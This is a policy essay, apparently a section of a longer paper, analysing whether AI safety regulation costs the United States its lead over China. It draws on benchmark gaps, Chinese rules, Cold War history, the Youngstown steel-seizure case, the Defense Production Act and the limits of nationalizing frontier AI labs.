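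Abiri's thirteen-month period also ends at a point that favors his argument. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of seventeen benchmarks, found that downloadable models came closest to the best closed ones around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to longform.social, Stanford's 2026 index put the American lead on one leading benchmark at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. If that figure is comparable with the earlier ones, the gap remains but has stopped closing.

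These numbers show that light regulation didn't produce a lasting lead, but they can't show how much ground the United States would have lost under heavier regulation, because it had hardly any binding rules for frontier developers in 2024. Delay may even matter more when a lead is short, since a month is a small part of a two-year lead but a third of a three-month one. Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, and Aschenbrenner forecasts that it would.

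### Do rules slow companies down?

Most of Abiri's evidence on this question comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies try new products under supervision before full approval, which cut the time to authorization by 40%. Companies that completed the tests later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave it more resources and set deadlines. IBM reported that shared standards for recording where data came from reduced by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use.

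Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A company that gets through a regulator's trial is likely one that investors would have backed anyway. In one survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. Abiri presents this as early evidence about AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. 9.9 months is a great improvement for a drug company, but it is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI.

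Abiri also draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Her article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) attributes Europe's failure to keep up with American technology companies mainly to shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. Bradford grants that digital regulation, including the privacy and competition laws that many people blame, imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms, but she thinks it matters far less. If she is right, Europe would still trail the United States after repealing its digital rules.

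Her argument applies reasonably well to AI, because which country leads probably depends more on chips, money and talent than on rules. But her argument is about a wide gap that built up over decades. When two countries are only months apart, even a minor cause of delay can determine which one is ahead on a given day.

Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. He concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. That seems right, but it is weaker than his opening claim that the promise of faster progress is false. The weaker claim implies that Δp is close to zero for some rules and well above zero for others.

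### Would arriving first make the country safer?

Abiri thinks that a country that races to build AI without rules gets new dangers sooner and hands the same capabilities to its adversaries a few months later. In the near term, he worries about disinformation that is cheap to produce. The remedies he discusses all depend on law: tamper-evident records of where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. For the next few years, he is more concerned about models that help non-experts make biological weapons, and after that about systems nobody can control.

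This is hard to reconcile with his evidence that AI spreads quickly. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and publish the result, American rules can't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received, and an American testing law would not have changed that.

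Rules that apply to something other than the model hold up better. A company that has to screen synthetic DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one regardless of which country's model helped design it. Such rules also don't slow AI developers, so their Δp is close to zero.

### The case that rules slow a leader

Until 2026 most of this was speculation, because the federal government had not held up a frontier model. That June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* described the resulting worry that American labs faced a "government-imposed speed limit" while Chinese labs had none. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that the country was putting itself at risk by departing from its strategy.

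People in the industry gave Axios more specific reasons. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that American labs had improved so fast partly because they kept overtaking each other. If the government holds back one lab's model, rival labs have less reason to hurry. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the intervention "hugely bearish" for investors, who may value a lab less if officials can delay its best products. Lower valuations would leave the labs with less money for computing power, and the labs' size and spending are among America's main advantages over China.

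The United States could lose much more ground if a rule restricted how companies use their models internally. Leading labs use their own models to do AI research. A lab waiting for permission to sell a model can still use it to build the next one, but a lab waiting for permission to use it internally loses a research tool, which delays every later model. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Aschenbrenner expects, a month lost at the start could grow into a much longer delay. This is the best argument for a high Δp, but it applies to only some of the rules that safety advocates want.

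Much of the industry's complaint was about unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is hard to build "when there's a moving target". A statute with published tests and a fixed deadline would meet that objection, and could well slow companies less than case-by-case decisions by officials would.

### The gap in late 2026

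How much a delay matters depends on how far ahead the United States is. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, while the best American models are closed. Comparing open and closed models is therefore a fair guide to the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so China was about three months behind.

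That number depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better Chinese model comes out. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service from October 23, which reduces the gap to about 52 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on another index that day, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Journalists and analysts can also describe the same gap very differently. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had caught up with the American frontier of "just weeks ago", while Raschka's method put it 95 days behind.

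The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, compared with Epoch's May estimate of four months for AI capabilities overall. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

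Two security evaluations that seem to contradict these measurements covered less than the news about them suggested. Axios reported in June 2026 that they had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity. According to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, researchers had found that GLM-5.2 could match the latest American models at finding security bugs but lagged behind them in other tasks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, judged the same model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

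The same thing happened in August with GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one well-known test of finding vulnerabilities but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. China had caught up in one important skill, but the headlines implied it had caught up across the whole field. An official who read only the headlines in June would have thought that the United States had no lead left to protect, or that each day of delay would now put it a day behind China.

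The real American lead may be longer than the published figures. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Raschka adds that labs may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models.

A lead of several months doesn't protect anyone from attack, though. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

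### Thirty days against three months

Suppose an American company finishes a model on March 1, and a Chinese lab will match it 93 days later, on June 2. The government examines the model for 30 days, the length of the voluntary channel created in June 2026, so the company releases it on March 31. If the Chinese lab keeps to its schedule, the public lead shrinks by about a third, from 93 days to 63.

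That does reduce the US lead, but only in released models. The company has had its model since March 1 and can use it for research, and federal agencies have been able to examine and use it too. The United States has lost nothing militarily and may have gained, since without the review the agencies might have seen the model only when everyone else did. In military terms, the Δp from dropping this review could therefore be negative.

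The Chinese lab's schedule may also slip. Chinese developers have trained models partly on answers from more capable American ones, a technique called distillation that requires access to the American models. SecureWorld's *Alert* cast doubt on whether restricting access works, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June while the government was restricting Mythos 5. But Z.ai must have done most of the training before the restriction began, so the release was a poor test of whether restrictions work.

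A later report suggests otherwise. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) relied on unnamed people familiar with Z.ai's plans, one of whom said that better American safeguards against distillation were partly why the company's next flagship model, due in November, was late.

The same report allows a comparison with a much stronger measure. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' sources, it expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The table applies these figures to the March example and generously assumes that the matching Chinese model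 would also arrive six months later.

| Case | American lead in released models |
|---|---|
| No review | 93 days |
| 30-day review, Chinese lab keeps to its schedule | 63 days |
| 30-day review, Chinese lab must wait for the release to learn from it | up to 93 days |
| 90-day review, Chinese lab keeps to its schedule | 3 days |
| 30-day review of three models in a row, with all work halted each time | 3 days |
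| No review, Chinese lab loses six months for lack of chips | about 275 days |

Losing the chips would delay Moonshot about six times as long as the review delays the American company. Even if the true effect were half as large, it would still be three times the delay from the review. An official whose only aim was to stay ahead of China should therefore care much more about who gets the chips than about a month of testing. The lower rows show that the answer also depends heavily on the design of the rule. A review that lasted 90 days, or that stopped a company from working while it waited, could use up nearly the whole lead.

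Moonshot's forecast is uncertain because it depends on a complete cutoff, and the company was already looking for ways around the controls. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described its search for chips in Europe two weeks before the rule took effect. Abiri argues that export controls have mainly led Chinese engineers to do more with less. His argument gained some support in November from Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.4, which the company says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Still, Moonshot is a leading Chinese developer, and its expectation that it will take twice as long between releases is evidence that the chips matter more than Abiri allows.

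### How China regulates its own companies

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, although American opponents of regulation often assume that Chinese companies face none. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must file details of their algorithms with the government, pass a security assessment and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Separate rules require labels on synthetic images, audio and video.

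These rules have caused delays. Abiri reports that Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed the assessment, twice as long as the American lead on Raschka's measure. Approvals then sped up. Regulators had approved eleven companies' services within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

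Beijing also softened the rules before they took effect. Regulators dropped an earlier draft's requirements that every service have a license and that companies guarantee their output was true, but kept the controls on content. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks this leniency is strategic and may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. China has thus combined strict controls on what chatbots may say with a fairly relaxed approach to how fast companies may develop them.

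Beijing makes these decisions in private, so outsiders have to infer its reasons, but it has plausible ones for steering laboratories rather than seizing them. Besides the levers the Cairo Review described, officials can use the filing system to hold back a public release without running the company. Seizure would put at risk the competition among Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek that has helped China catch up. It would also make foreign chips harder to get. A data center in Europe may rent processors to a private start-up, but it would probably hesitate to rent them to an arm of the Chinese state, and Washington would have a simpler case for blocking the deal.

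China's record rebuts the claim that only American companies would have to obey rules. It is much weaker evidence that rules don't slow progress. China was catching up, which is easier than leading because a follower can copy, and nobody knows how quickly it would have moved without the filing system. Its rules also deal mainly with public services and their content, while the American argument is about testing models for dangerous abilities. ERNIE Bot's six-month wait suggests that a slow review can set a company back considerably in China as well.

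The more important difference is that Beijing can set its rules aside more easily than Washington can. The officials who enforce China's filing system answer to the same leadership that wants the country to win, so regulation is one way the state controls its companies. If Beijing wants a model released sooner, it can approve the filing sooner. An American president who wanted to skip a review required by statute would have to persuade Congress to change the law, or break it and face the company in court.

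## Do law and public opinion hold back a state that feels threatened?

A president who overrides a civilian AI law faces a larger domestic penalty, K, if judges, legislators and voters think she had no right to do it. Realists expect the part of K that comes from legitimacy to shrink as people become more afraid. The Cold War is the best American test of that expectation, because the United States spent more than forty years facing a rival that could have destroyed it.

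### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

*The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941), by an American political scientist, considered a future in which "specialists on violence" would displace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. Lasswell's main reason was that once bombers put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, whoever ran a country's defense would also have to manage its factories, incomes and morale. Legislatures would close, or meet briefly to ratify what the leaders had decided. The leaders would use war scares to keep people willing to go without consumer goods.

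Lasswell thought the garrison state was probable but not inevitable. He wanted friends of democracy to delay it as long as they could and, if it came anyway, to preserve as many democratic values as possible within it. Safety advocates who have given up on preventing securitization are in much the same position. Lasswell also asked whether a garrison state would do less harm if civilians held more of the top posts. Leicht now wants civilian agencies to serve a similar purpose.

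In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, Friedberg (2000) accepts Tilly's claim that war made the modern state in Europe, and tries to explain why the Cold War didn't turn the United States into a garrison state. His explanation combines institutions, interest groups and ideas. Congress and the president shared power, so anyone who wanted a stronger central state had to win over many people who could say no. Groups that stood to lose from a stronger state fought back, and a widespread distrust of central power gave them the better arguments. Many senior officials shared that distrust, and some of the most powerful were among the firmest opponents of a bigger state, whereas Friedberg notes that national leaders elsewhere have usually been keen state-builders.

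He tests this on the systems the United States built between 1945 and about 1961 to raise money and soldiers, support key industries, make arms and carry out military research. In each case he compares the outcome with the alternatives that had serious support at the time, all of which would have required a more intrusive state.

Congress cut income tax over President Truman's veto in April 1948, weeks after communists took power in Czechoslovakia. Taxes rose again for the Korean War, but President Eisenhower then held military spending down because he feared for the economy. Truman also asked for universal military training for young men, but Congress never put it into effect and relied on a selective draft that ended in 1973. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property and control wages and prices. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according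 to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Adam Levin (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, dates the end of the requisition power to June 30, about four weeks before the armistice ended the fighting in Korea.

The common view among academics, according to the Claremont Review of Books, is that a huge security state grew anyway. The magazine cites Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* as an influential example. Friedberg calls this view "incomplete and disproportionate" rather than wrong. The American state was bigger in 1950 than in 1930, but much smaller than many influential people thought it had to be for the country to survive. Hogan, too, allows that the outcome could have been much worse. He and Friedberg disagree mainly about whether to compare the state of 1950 with that of 1930 or with the larger one that might have been built.

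Another explanation, from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, is that nuclear weapons gave the United States a formidable military without a strong government. Friedberg replies that other nuclear strategies had powerful supporters and would have required far more from society. He adds that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and responded very differently. This shows that the weapons didn't determine the outcome, although the Soviet Union was already a dictatorship long before it acquired them.

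Friedberg's evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that a frightened state always takes whatever it wants, but it is less reassuring about AI. Taxes and conscription need the active cooperation of Congress and millions of citizens. Private investors have already paid for the AI labs, so a president who wanted control of a frontier model wouldn't have to raise a tax or draft anyone, and opponents would have fewer chances to refuse. Distrust of central power also did little to keep the state out of nuclear technology, the Cold War technology that people most often compare with AI. In 1946 Congress itself gave a civilian commission a government monopoly over the material for atomic bombs.

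Friedberg also thinks that restraint helped the United States win the Cold War by preserving its economic vitality and public support for a long contest. If he is right, some of the measures that Congress refused would have lowered the chance of winning (a negative Δp), so Americans who wanted to beat the Soviet Union had a good reason to refuse them.

### The steel seizure

Courts can restrain a president within weeks, faster than budgets or elections can, as the Supreme Court did in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers called a nationwide strike for April 9. Nearly all weapons needed steel, and President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops. A few hours before the strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills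 as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

The government's lawyers argued that the president had an "inherent power" to prevent a national catastrophe. But Congress had given Truman other options. As Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, the Taft–Hartley Act let him order the strikers back to work for eighty days, though he had vetoed that law and many people saw it as hostile to labor. The Defense Production Act had its own seizure procedure, which the government's lawyers dismissed as too slow.

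On June 2 the Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave the president the power to seize the mills, and that taking private property to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities." Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done. The table sets out his three categories, with invented AI examples.

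| What Congress has done | The president's power | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest: the president's own powers plus everything Congress can delegate | A law lets the president withhold a dangerous model for ninety days, and she does |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain: a "zone of twilight" in which events may matter more than legal theory | No law covers model releases, and she orders a company to withhold one |
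| Ruled it out, openly or by implication | Weakest: the president's own powers minus those of Congress | A law ends the order after ninety days unless Congress renews it, and she ignores the deadline |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided three ways to handle such a problem and Truman had used none. Black added that in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor emergencies and had voted it down. Truman therefore lost partly because Congress had legislated. If it never had, Jackson would probably have put the seizure in the twilight zone, where he thought "congressional inertia, indifference or quiescence" might invite a president to act alone.

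The other opinions also suggest that the existing statutes mattered. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted that a president must always have specific legal authority for such a seizure. The three dissenters thought the military and economic emergencies justified it. So seven of the nine justices left at least some room for a president to act without such authority.

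This is the best legal argument for passing a civilian AI law early. A president who orders a company to withhold a frontier model today can say that Congress has never addressed the question. If Congress passed a testing law with an emergency procedure, a president who ignored the procedure would be in Truman's position. The same law would help a president who followed it, because courts would presume her order was valid. A badly drafted emergency clause might therefore give the president more power than she would have without the law. Jackson suspected that the founders left emergency powers out of the Constitution because they thought such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies."

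A steel mill is also easier to give back than software. The steel companies got their mills back in working order. If the government had copied an AI model's parameters, a judge could order it to delete them, but couldn't erase what military engineers had learned in the meantime. The Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, which is fast for a constitutional case but is more than half of America's three-month lead in AI. A company could ask for a temporary order within days, but in 1952 an appeals court suspended the first injunction on the day a judge issued it.

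### When judges defer

Courts are much more cautious about questioning a president on national security than on a labor dispute. Jackson would have given the president "the widest latitude" to command force against the outside world, but not when he turned that force inward. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. A model that finds security holes in American banks can also find them in Chinese networks, so a president could describe taking it from a company in California as defense against a foreign threat.

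In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court, with Jackson dissenting, accepted the army's claim that it had to exclude Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress had supported the president by making it a crime to disobey the army's orders, which shows how little a legislature protects people when it shares the executive's fear. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute clearly allowed it. The justices noted that Congress had long tolerated similar settlements and had passed related laws. Such laws had counted against the president in the steel case, but here they counted in his favor, and a vague AI law might do the same.

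But courts still don't always defer to the president. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Supreme Court had recently relied on the major questions doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Under that doctrine, judges doubt that Congress would grant vast powers in ambiguous words. A president who claimed authority over all frontier models under an old statute might well meet the same objection.

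A bigger gap in this protection is that courts can rule only if someone sues. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it. The delay helped TikTok and the companies that did business with it, so the parties best placed to sue had little reason to. If a president waived a testing law so that American labs could move faster, the labs would have little reason to sue either, and ordinary citizens would struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require. *Youngstown* therefore protects a company against seizure much better than it protects the public against a president who stops enforcing a safety rule.

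### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act is the most obvious source of congressional authority for a president seeking control over AI companies. The Act no longer lets the president requisition property, and a court might read Congress's decision to let that power lapse as a refusal to grant it. The Act's remaining powers are still considerable. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined the Act in February 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

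Rozenshtein argues that the answer depends on what the government demands. The Defense Production Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first when it buys a product that a company already sells, and officials regularly use this power. The Act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions she thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so nobody knows how far courts would let it extend.

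Hegseth probably wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, without the contract terms that restricted its use. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could respond that it had never sold such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act doesn't clearly let the government order one. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if training a model counts as expression.

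A threat can work even if the legal case behind it is weak. Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably have to comply first and sue afterwards, and many would prefer to negotiate. Anthropic didn't give way, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat within days. The administration instead declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned it across the government. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, had already objected, warning in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support and weaken the country against China.

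Presidents have stretched the Defense Production Act far without much resistance. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a "general-purpose tool" that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. Biden used it for clean energy. In October 2026, Trump used it to support gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Such spending encourages companies to act without compelling them, but it accustoms people to a very broad idea of national defense.

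Congress has some control over the Act because most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. It has renewed them at least 53 times, but let them lapse for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in the fall of 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the president use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, which suggests that legislators of both parties still want limits. This limit would be modest, though, because the president declares national emergencies. Nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

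### Forty companies

The federal government's share purchases since 2025 are the strongest recent evidence that the restraints Friedberg described have weakened. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel and became its largest shareholder, paying largely with grants it had already promised the company. By November 2026 it had stakes in 40 companies in fields including chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) had counted 12 companies the previous winter, and Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, counted 34 deals by early October. These tallies may include different kinds of stake, but that probably explains at most part of the increase.

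Congress did little to stop this, which is the inertia that Jackson warned about. In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, the Cato Institute complains that the portfolio grew without a vote. Inside Government Contracts' *Forging a Modern Strategic Production Base* (2025) found nothing in the relevant part of the Defense Production Act that expressly lets the government own part of a private company. Congress may yet approve the practice, because the House bill would set terms for buying shares under the Act. Those terms would limit how presidents buy shares but strengthen their legal right to do so.

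Businesses have also resisted less than Friedberg's history would suggest. According to the Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, the government took some of its stakes in companies after officials made threats, such as a threat to block the foreign purchase of U.S. Steel. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately pitched a government stake to officials before any politician publicly proposed one. A company that hopes to gain from a partnership with the state is unlikely to sue the state.

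Americans still voice distrust of central power, but it does little to restrain the government. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes outright government ownership and softer forms such as equity stakes, whoever proposes them. It warns that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed. David Sacks objected similarly that America wouldn't really win the race if it beat China but ended up with Chinese-style social control. Trump endorsed government stakes a few hours later. In June 2026 the Cato Institute described Republican opposition to his earlier purchases of such stakes as muted.

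The share purchases show that a president can extend state control over private industry without asking Congress and with few consequences. Buying shares isn't the same as suspending a law, and most of these companies don't make AI models. But for soft nationalization, at least, K looks low even before anyone declares an emergency.

### What the public objects to

American voters are wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll found in October 2026. On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). At the time, national politicians were telling voters that the country had to build faster than China.

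These votes show that a national race doesn't automatically end local opposition, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen in a security crisis. Opponents of data centers mostly complained about utility bills, water and air pollution, and nobody had asked them to choose between lower electricity bills and protection from a Chinese attack.

Hostility to AI companies can also make voters more willing to let the state take control of those companies. Lichtenberg describes growing unease among Trump's supporters about lost jobs and the power of a few technologists. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the shares of the largest AI companies for a public fund, and Trump said a public "partnership" with them would be "a beautiful thing." Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that the government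 would nationalize their companies.

Sanders and Trump were talking mostly about sharing wealth, so their proposals aren't securitizing moves. But people who already fear AI and dislike the companies may be receptive to one. Lasswell expected rulers to spread fear to keep the public obedient. With AI, much of that fear already exists, some of it because of the companies' own warnings. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, a president who took the most capable models away from their makers might become more popular, which would make K negative.

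The effect of public opinion therefore depends on what a president wants to override. A president who drops safety tests to beat China goes against voters who think AI is already moving too fast, but one who takes control of the models may be giving many of the same voters what they want. Public opinion is a weaker check on a seizure, while the courts are a stronger one, because a company will sue over a seizure but not over a waived test. A president in a hurry might do both, taking a model for the military and exempting it from testing. The company could challenge the seizure in public, but voters might never hear about the missing tests if officials had classified everything about the model.

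## Does the state's dependence on experts limit what it can take over?

A president who takes a frontier model for the military still needs people who can run it, fix it and build the next one, and nearly all of them work for private companies. These experts could restrain her by persuading her that a takeover wouldn't make the country safer. They may also have skills she can't seize, in which case the takeover would yield less than she hoped. In the override model, that shortfall lowers Δp, the gain leaders expect from setting a rule aside, provided they anticipate it.

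### How experts change what leaders want

In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) describes how specialists can shape a government's aims. He calls such specialists an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas thinks that states often don't know their own interests on technical subjects, though many theories of international relations assume they do. In his view, officials turn to specialists to find out what those interests are, especially after a shock has made the old procedures useless. If the specialists then take jobs inside the government, their ideas can outlast the crisis.

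The main example from military affairs is nuclear arms control, which Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces to a group of American strategists and scientists. Some of them thought that countries armed themselves because their interests clashed, and others thought that the weapons themselves caused much of the tension, but both camps wanted limits on weapons in the short run. One member of the group, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a government study of how to defend the country against nuclear attack. The work convinced him that no effort would save Americans from enormous losses in a major nuclear war, because the Soviet Union would try to match whatever the United States did.

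Most senior officers found these theories odd. But the government based its negotiations on them, Soviet officials gradually adopted them, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The arms controllers argued that a missile defense wouldn't help either side prevail, since the other would just build more missiles. This argument lowered the estimate of Δp, the gain in the chance of prevailing, while V, the value of prevailing, stayed as high as ever. They therefore didn't have to convince anyone that the rivalry was unimportant. An AI expert who wants a president to keep a testing law could try the same approach without trying to change the president's opinion of China.

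How often this works is much less clear. By Adler's own account, the government selected the ideas it liked, and rival experts were available. Haas concedes that power still limits what experts can achieve, that politics tends to settle the questions they disagree on, and that studies of American science policy had found only slight and passing influence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Such research can show that experts sometimes matter, but not how many groups of experts a government has ignored.

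AI researchers are also badly divided. Some signed the 2023 statement comparing AI with nuclear war, while Aschenbrenner urged the government to move faster. Experts can raise a leader's sense of the stakes as easily as they can lower it. The physicist Leo Szilard raised it in 1939, when he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

### What a government gets when it takes over a laboratory

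The argument about skills requires only that the state can't seize everything it wants, not that experts agree with each other or that leaders listen to them. jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, explores this limit in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a thought experiment from early 2026 in which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic escalates until the government controls the company.

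In the scenario, the government first forces the lab to hand over an existing model. This works, but within three months the model is no longer the best available, and within a year it may trail what hobbyists can run at home. The government then asks for the newest model, finds that the lab has trained it to refuse some military requests, and compels the lab to retrain it. This damages the lab. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors begin to price in political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government rescues the lab in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows it further and leaves the government in control of a company that has fallen behind.

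The state would depend on experts largely because of their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people haven't written down and often couldn't. According to jhallard, nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model. Labs rely on a fairly small number of researchers to judge which experiments to trust and which unexpected results to pursue. These researchers can leave easily, since California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, many senior researchers are already rich, and quite a few chose their employer for its mission. Meta hired top researchers away from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still wasn't back among the leading labs. Since that spending wasn't enough to create a frontier lab, a federal order probably wouldn't be either.

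The scenario is invented, and its author says that many of the details will prove wrong. But even a mild version matters when the American lead is about three months. If a takeover of the leading labs slowed them by a quarter while Chinese labs carried on as before, the lead would shrink by a quarter of a day every day, and a 93-day lead would be gone in 372 days. If the labs' speed halved, the lead would last 186 days.

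The argument is weaker for short takeovers. By the same arithmetic, thirty days at three-quarters speed would set the country back about a week. A president who thinks the danger will pass, or everything will be decided, within a month can accept that. Tacit knowledge gives her a good reason not to run a lab for years, but hardly any reason not to seize its best model immediately. Jhallard's account also assumes that the staff would object. The physicists of the Manhattan Project worked long hours under an Army general, with censored mail and guarded fences, because most of them feared a German bomb. Researchers who came to fear China as much might keep working too. In that case, coercion would slow the work less just as the perceived stakes rose, which is the same problem Prussia's Estates had with K.

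Labs also rely on outside companies for most of their computing, but these cloud providers seem a weaker obstacle to a takeover than the researchers. A copied model is useless without machines to run it, but jhallard grants that labs have a lot in common with steel mills when it comes to their land, power supplies and buildings full of processors. Officials could push chips and electricity toward a more obedient lab, or hand it a working data center within weeks. The big cloud companies sell a great deal to the government and have little reason to fight for a lab's principles. They do have an interest in the lab's survival, since its orders help pay for their construction, and that gives a president some reason to be careful.

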